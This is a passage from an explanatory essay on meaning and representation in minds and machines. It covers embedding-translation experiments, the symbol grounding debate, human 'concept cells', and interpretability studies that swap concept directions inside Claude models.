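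They measured accuracy by translating a text's embedding and checking whether the result was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. When the two models had different underlying designs, vec2vec was right 82 to 100 percent of the time, while comparing the untranslated embeddings gave almost no correct matches. The results for models with the same underlying design are less impressive because their embeddings were already similar enough to match without translation.

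The system worked less well on material unlike its training data. Its accuracy on medical records ranged from 1 to 100 percent, depending on the pair of models. For translations to or from a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 percent. The system also needed a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81 percent after training on 50,000 embeddings from the first model, but only 1 percent after training on 10,000.

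*mini-vec2vec* (2025) used linear transformations for the same task. Such a transformation could alter all the small network's patterns for elephants, dogs and cats without affecting its answers. If such a simple change can translate one model's embeddings into another's, the individual numbers matter less than the relations between them.

### What similarity rules out

These results don't contradict Putnam. The experimenters found the right matches using only relations within each system, but they kept one relation fixed, which Putnam didn't do.

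Suppose the symbols "Rex", "Tom" and "Pip" are at certain distances from one another inside a computer, and these are the same as the differences between the three animals:

| Pair of symbols | Distance between symbols | Difference on ordinary reading | Difference on shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rex" and "Tom" | 3 | Dog and cat: 3 | Cat and mouse: 4 |
| "Tom" and "Pip" | 4 | Cat and mouse: 4 | Mouse and dog: 6 |
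| "Rex" and "Pip" | 6 | Dog and mouse: 6 | Cat and dog: 3 |

If closeness between symbols has to stand for similarity between animals, only the ordinary reading fits. But Putnam would reinterpret closeness too. He could let it stand for a different relation that holds between the cat and the mouse to degree 3, the mouse and the dog to degree 4, and the cat and the dog to degree 6. The shuffled reading would then fit.

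Someone could reasonably reply that similarity is a real relation and Putnam's substitute is contrived. Lewis made much the same reply about plus and quus. In a neural network, closeness between patterns also affects how the system behaves, so it isn't just a label.

Even so, the distances would fit three towns that were 3, 4 and 6 miles apart just as well. Nothing in the numbers makes the symbols about animals rather than towns. A larger system is less likely to fit something unrelated by accident, but it could still fit a thing without being about it, just as a map of one island might happen to fit another island that the mapmaker had never heard of.

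The experiments therefore show that relations can identify a concept's role in a system, but they don't show what the concept refers to. Goldstone and Rogosky themselves write that finding equivalent concepts doesn't tell us what the concepts mean. Jha and colleagues could interpret the translated embeddings because they could use the second model to find where any English text belonged.

In 1991, computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made the bolder claim that if someone replaced every name in a sufficiently large database of facts with a code such as G001, people could work out the original names. They may be right, but people would do it using what they already knew about the world. The database might still understand nothing, even though the codes would mean something to people.

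### Symbol grounding

In 1990, Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could look up a character, then the characters in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them meant. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

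The matching experiments suggest that an English speaker might decipher the dictionary by comparing the relations among its characters with the relations among things she already knows. Someone with no first language has no other system of words to compare the dictionary with. But a child does have what she sees and touches, which is why Harnad thought symbols needed some basis in the senses.

Chalmers thinks Harnad's question is about representations, not computational tokens. He suspects that Harnad, like Searle, confused the two when he concluded that no purely computational system can understand anything.

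Chalmers then divides the problem in two. Causal grounding connects a representation with things outside the system and can provide external content. Internal grounding gives a representation enough internal structure to carry content of its own. Harnad proposed using sensory images for internal grounding, but Chalmers thinks patterns of activity in a network might be enough. He considers the two kinds compatible, since a complete theory of meaning may need both.

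Goldstone and Rogosky found that connections from outside a system can help the relations inside it produce correct matches. In a test with fifteen points and 0.6 percent noise, their program matched 31 percent of the points correctly. They then started it with a strong hint about one correct match. If the hint had helped with only that point, accuracy could have risen to no more than 35.6 percent, but it rose much further. Similarly, a child who learns what "dog" refers to may find it easier to work out what "cat" and "puppy" refer to.

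In his 1993 exchange with Harnad, Searle argued that if "grounding" means giving symbols content, it is just another name for the original problem, and if it means anything else, it is irrelevant. Harnad replied that a robot does more than follow syntax if its symbols are causally connected with objects and it behaves exactly as the interpretation of those symbols would lead us to expect. But he admitted that this might not give the symbols meaning of their own, and might only make it more natural for us to treat them as meaningful.

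Internal grounding is open to the same doubt. A pattern in a network might have a structure that suits elephants much better than apples, so anyone who knew about both would interpret it correctly. But Chalmers would still have to explain how the structure could make the pattern be about elephants when nobody was there to interpret it.

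## What brain cells and language models show about the same-level claim

Chalmers thought the brain fits the same-level claim because its rules operate on neurons, whereas a thought about an elephant involves many neurons. But researchers have since recorded single human neurons that respond to one particular person and almost nothing else. If one of these cells carries the thought of that person, the brain's rules and its meanings may sometimes be at the same level.

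### Neurons that respond to one person

Neuroscientists had been speculating about such cells since the 1960s. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the name "grandmother cell" to Lettvin, who suggested that some cells respond to the sight of a familiar person, such as one's grandmother.

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded brain activity in eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had put electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. Fine wires at the tips also picked up the activity of neurons in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

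The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects. When a picture made a neuron fire, they later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same thing. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face.

Over 21 sessions they recorded 993 "units", each either one neuron or a small cluster whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object.

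In one patient, a neuron fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly responded to the other 80 pictures. A neuron in another patient fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not at pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. It also fired at her written name, which looks nothing like her face. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person and that person's name.

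Another patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A cluster of neurons in this patient's hippocampus responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to the words "Eiffel Tower". The cluster's activity therefore matched the patient's belief about the building, although the two buildings also look somewhat alike.

Researchers now call these neurons "concept cells". Some also respond to speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written or spoken name.

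In the latest follow-up, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 86 that responded to exactly one picture and to the written name of what it showed. Each patient learned a story linking up to 12 pictures that had made neurons fire, then recalled the items in order.

In the hippocampus and the nearby amygdala, these cells fired more when the patient recalled the cell's own item than when they recalled another. This happened in the five seconds before the picture appeared on the screen, so the cells were not just reacting to something the patient saw. They became active again during deep sleep that night, though not in the order of the story.

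### One cell or several

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that recordings like these support models in which a single unit stands for a single thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already warned against that conclusion. Some of their units responded to more than one person, and the researchers could show each patient only a tiny fraction of what the patient knew about.

They also pointed out that if each cell responded to only one thing, they should hardly ever have found the right picture for it. Suppose a patient knew 10,000 people, places and things, and each unit responded to just one of them. In an average session the researchers recorded about 47 units and had begun with about 94 pictures, so the number of responsive units they could expect was:

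47 × 94 / 10,000 ≈ 0.44

They actually found about six per session. They had chosen pictures their patients were likely to recognize, which would raise the expected number, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

A defender of single-cell concepts could reply that a cell can respond to several things and still stand for only one. A smoke alarm may go off when someone burns the toast, but it is still an alarm for fires. This is a good reply when the cell responds only weakly to the other things. The Oprah Winfrey neuron, for example, responded less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

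It doesn't work as well for the cells that Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*. One of them responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, though all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. Another responded to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* Arruda and Quian Quiroga think such cells reflect associations from the patient's own experience. They also think each concept has a small group of cells that partly overlaps with the groups for related concepts.

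Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 fire for Jennifer Aniston, and cells 3, 4 and 5 fire for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. If cell 3 fires, the patient could be thinking of either actress, and only the other cells that fire with it show which.

Other researchers have found information spread across more neurons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that, among 721 neurons in 24 people, the code for five visual categories was distributed across many cells. But representing a broad category might involve many neurons even if representing a particular person did not.

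Cao and colleagues suggested in 2025 that some of these neurons may respond to visual features that several faces share, and not to the people themselves. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and that the neurons fired too late to be involved in seeing a face. Quian Quiroga is defending his own interpretation, but facial features can't easily explain why a cell responds to a written name.

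### Whether concept cells refute the same-level claim

If single neurons carry concepts, part of the brain is a symbolic system by Chalmers's definition. He couldn't avoid this conclusion by pointing out that neurons are made of molecules, which also obey rules, because he rejected the same argument about the bits inside a LISP symbol.

This would not refute the same-level claim by itself, because a neuron might follow rules while getting its content from something else. Searle would say that it comes from the biology. It is harder for Chalmers to say this, because he also thinks that the brain's pattern of causes is enough for its internal content. The argument against him would be:

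1. The pattern in which neurons affect one another is enough for the brain's internal content.
2. Some of that content belongs to single neurons.
3. Single neurons are what the rules of that pattern operate on.
4. Therefore, rules at one level are sometimes enough for content at that same level.

If concepts belong to small groups of neurons, the second premise is false and the same-level claim narrowly survives. A single concept cell's firing is good evidence by itself about whom the patient is looking at, unlike the activity of a single unit in the networks Chalmers had in mind.

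A better reply is that a concept cell has its content only through its connections. Suppose surgeons removed the Jennifer Aniston neuron and kept it alive in a dish. They could make it fire, but nobody would think the dish contained a thought about Jennifer Aniston. The cell's electrical pulses are much like any other neuron's, and it represented her only because of what made it fire and what its firing caused.

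Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe concept cells as pointers to details stored in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, likewise argue that a full memory combines the activity of these cells with sensory details in the neocortex. On this view, a concept cell is like a call number in a library catalog, which helps a reader find a book about elephants but contains nothing about elephants.

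The case of a patient known as H.M. suggests that concepts do not exist only in concept cells. Surgeons treating his epilepsy removed, from both sides of his brain, much of the region where researchers later found these cells. He could no longer form new memories, but he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge.

People lose concepts in semantic dementia, a disease that damages the front of the temporal lobes. Researchers have recorded few single neurons there, so some concepts may depend on single cells in that region.

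The appeal to connections also supports the case for meaning in symbolic programs. If a neuron that means nothing alone can have content because of its place in a system, a defender of LISP can use functional role semantics to say the same about a symbol.

The same-level claim is hard to test in the brain because researchers can record only a tiny sample of its neurons. They can examine every number inside a language model, but people disagree about whether there is any content there to find.

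### The levels of a language model

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how they work. In outline:

1. A program divides a text into words or parts of words and replaces each with an identification number.
2. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each piece.
3. Many layers of arithmetic change these vectors, using the other words in the text.
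4. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The identification numbers are as arbitrary as the label ELEPHANT. If engineers swapped the numbers assigned to "elephant" and "apple", and also swapped the two corresponding entries in the table of vectors, the model would work exactly as before.

The vectors are less arbitrary. As with text embeddings, words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The vectors also change with context, so by the later layers, the vector for "play" in "the children play" differs from the one in "theatrical play".

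A language model is therefore subsymbolic by Chalmers's criterion. The arithmetic operates on individual numbers, but people interpret a pattern across many of them as standing for an elephant. Taking in and producing words doesn't make the model symbolic, since people also read and speak in words.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that act as representations in Claude, a language model made by their company, Anthropic. They found a direction in the space of vectors for each word piece in the model's vocabulary. Moving a vector in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to produce the word "spider", immediately or later in the text.

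To find these directions, they measured how a small change in a vector *h*, partway through the model, affects the vectors in the final layer. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

The model uses a matrix *W* to turn its final vectors into scores for words. Each row of *WJ* is the direction for one word. Averaging across texts picks out a general tendency to produce "spider" rather than an effect that occurs in only one text.

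In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the sentence nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vectors and changed nothing else. For example, a vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

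In the same test on 50 questions that required an unstated step, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new step 70 percent of the time in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" direction partly encoded the number 6. Exchanging the animals took effect at an earlier stage of processing than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

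If a direction represents France, it should affect the model's answers to more than one kind of question. Replacing the direction for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

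Outsiders have begun to examine the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, while the Anthropic team was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but neither is a full independent replication.

### Whether concepts could describe everything the model does

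Chalmers predicted that a network would stop working properly if someone swapped the patterns for two concepts. Claude's answer was wrong after the swap, but wrong in an orderly way, like the LISP program's answer if someone turns Clyde into a dog.

This is a problem for Chalmers, because he counts a system as truly subsymbolic only if no description in terms of concepts fully captures how it works. "Identify the animal, then look up its legs" seems to describe what Claude did quite well. If rules like this fully described how Claude works, Claude would be symbolic by his standard.

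So far they don't cover everything. Even in the best models, the exchange failed on 30 percent of the questions. The word directions active at any one time accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped its "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using information about the language that the "Spanish" direction did not control.

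These gaps don't prove that Chalmers's condition holds, because researchers might describe the rest of the process with other concepts. The method finds only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and other researchers have found patterns for concepts such as parts of speech and line length.

A small share of a vector's variation can also have a large effect on the model's answer. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into the part that word directions could capture, typically 6 or 7 percent of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part for another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the large part.

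Oddly, Chalmers's condition therefore implies that the more completely researchers can explain a model's answers by saying that it uses a concept of a spider, the weaker the case that it is subsymbolic, and the more vulnerable the model is to Searle's argument.

The distinction also depends on which numbers one treats as the basic units. In the small network for animals, the elephant's pattern was (11, 7), and both units helped to represent its size. Suppose someone replaces every pattern (*a*, *b*) with:

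((*a* + *b*) / 2, (*a* − *b*) / 2)

The elephant becomes (9, 2), the dog (3, 9) and the cat (1, 8). With suitable new weights, the network gives the same answers. But the first unit now stands for size and the second for tameness, so the network has become symbolic. It is hard to believe that this change could add or remove meaning.

Engineers could similarly rotate the vectors that pass between a language model's layers so that one number represented "spider" and nothing else. They couldn't do this for every word at once, because the vocabulary has more items than a vector has numbers. So a language model has to spread some of its representations over many numbers, but which ones it spreads depends partly on how we describe the model.

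### The dispute over meaning in language models

The present dispute largely began in 2020, when the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn what language means from the form of texts alone. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually replaces one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus does not know what to say.

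*Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak 2025) groups Bender and Koller's octopus with Searle's Chinese room because both are meant to show that computers deal only with relations among symbols. But Searle's man gives perfect answers, whereas the octopus eventually fails. Current language models can give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, which poses a problem for Bender and Koller's argument but not for Searle's. Bender and Koller could reply that the models learned from texts in which people had already given such advice.

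Some critics go further and deny that language models have even the syntax (here meaning grammar) of human languages. Andrea Moro and colleagues argued in 2023 that the models do not distinguish real languages from "impossible" ones, whose rules no human language follows. Gvoždiak points to contrary evidence from Julie Kallini and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a small model learned English much better than impossible languages.

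On the other side, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that "meaning without reference" is possible. Gvoždiak places them, along with Vladimír Havlík for a 2025 paper, among writers who question the sharp division between syntax and semantics, often because they think meaning depends on how expressions are used in inferences.

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them. These norms leave traces in the texts people write, so a model could learn them without seeing the things the words refer to. Searle would object that the man in the Chinese room also conforms to the norms of Chinese but doesn't understand it. Gubelmann's argument is stronger against the view that words must be connected to objects to have meaning than against the view that a speaker must understand them.

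The dispute remains open. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still presents a skeptical case alongside the replies to it. But the systems have changed since 2020. The textbook covers models that process images as well as text, and systems that act, observe the results and adjust what they do. An argument about learning from text alone doesn't apply to these systems. As with the robot reply, though, their connections with the world might give them only external content.

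### Representation and internal content

The experiment with the spider and the ant is good evidence that the "spider" direction plays some of the role in Claude that a thought about spiders plays in a person. For someone who thinks a state's content is its role, this is also evidence of content. Searle would disagree, because the researchers call the direction "spider" only on account of the English word it leads the model to produce, and English speakers had already given that word its meaning. With enough time, the man in the Chinese room could carry out the whole experiment by hand and see the answer change from 8 to 6 without learning that either number was about legs.

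Searle came to tie content to consciousness, so whether Claude has subjective experience matters here. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and Hugging Face concludes that their results don't settle it.

Recordings from neurons don't establish internal content either. They show that a picture of Jennifer Aniston makes a certain cell in a patient's brain fire, but they don't show that the cell's activity is about her. Researchers treat that activity as part of a thought about her because the patient can tell them who is in the picture, and they assume that the patient's words have meaning.

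Claude can give reports like this too. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport and name it, the "soccer" direction was active and Claude answered "Soccer". When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". Claude's report depended on what was going on inside it, as a patient's does, but Searle would not accept that Claude meant anything by the word.
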